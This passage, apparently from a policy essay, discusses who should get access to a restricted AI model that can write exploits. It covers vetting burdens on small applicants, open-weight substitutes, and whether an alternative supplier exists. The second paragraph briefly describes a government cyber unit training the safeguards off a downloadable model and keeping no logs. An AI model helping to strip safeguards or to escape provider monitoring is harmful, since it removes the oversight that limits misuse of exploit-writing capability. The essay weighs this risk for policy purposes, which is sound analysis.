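Demands for paperwork would burden small and poor applicants most. A village water authority may be honest and competent but have no security certificate, English-speaking lawyer or public record. The provider could pay for an independent check, or accept a reference from a national cybersecurity agency if that agency is trustworthy. Startups that build products on a restricted model face a second burden if they have to vet their own customers. Verbrugge and colleagues warn that due diligence is hardest for smaller companies,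 because they have fewer staff and less influence over the businesses they deal with.

Refused applicants may also turn to a model with downloadable weights. The interior ministry's cyber unit could run such a model on its own computers, train away the safeguards and keep no logs. If the model were nearly as good at writing exploits, refusal would prevent little harm, and the provider would lose its chance to see what the unit was doing. A cybersecurity specialist quoted by Bloomberg Government similarly warned, about the June 2026 export order, that broad restrictions can "push workarounds into less transparent channels".

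The State Department's guidance treats availability from other suppliers as one factor among several. Arms dealers could use this argument to defend any sale, so a reviewer who relies on it should have to name the substitute and test it on the task that makes the applicant dangerous. If the substitute fails, refusal still protects people until a better one appears. If it succeeds, the provider should reconsider that restriction for everyone, including the small applicants who couldn't produce the paperwork.
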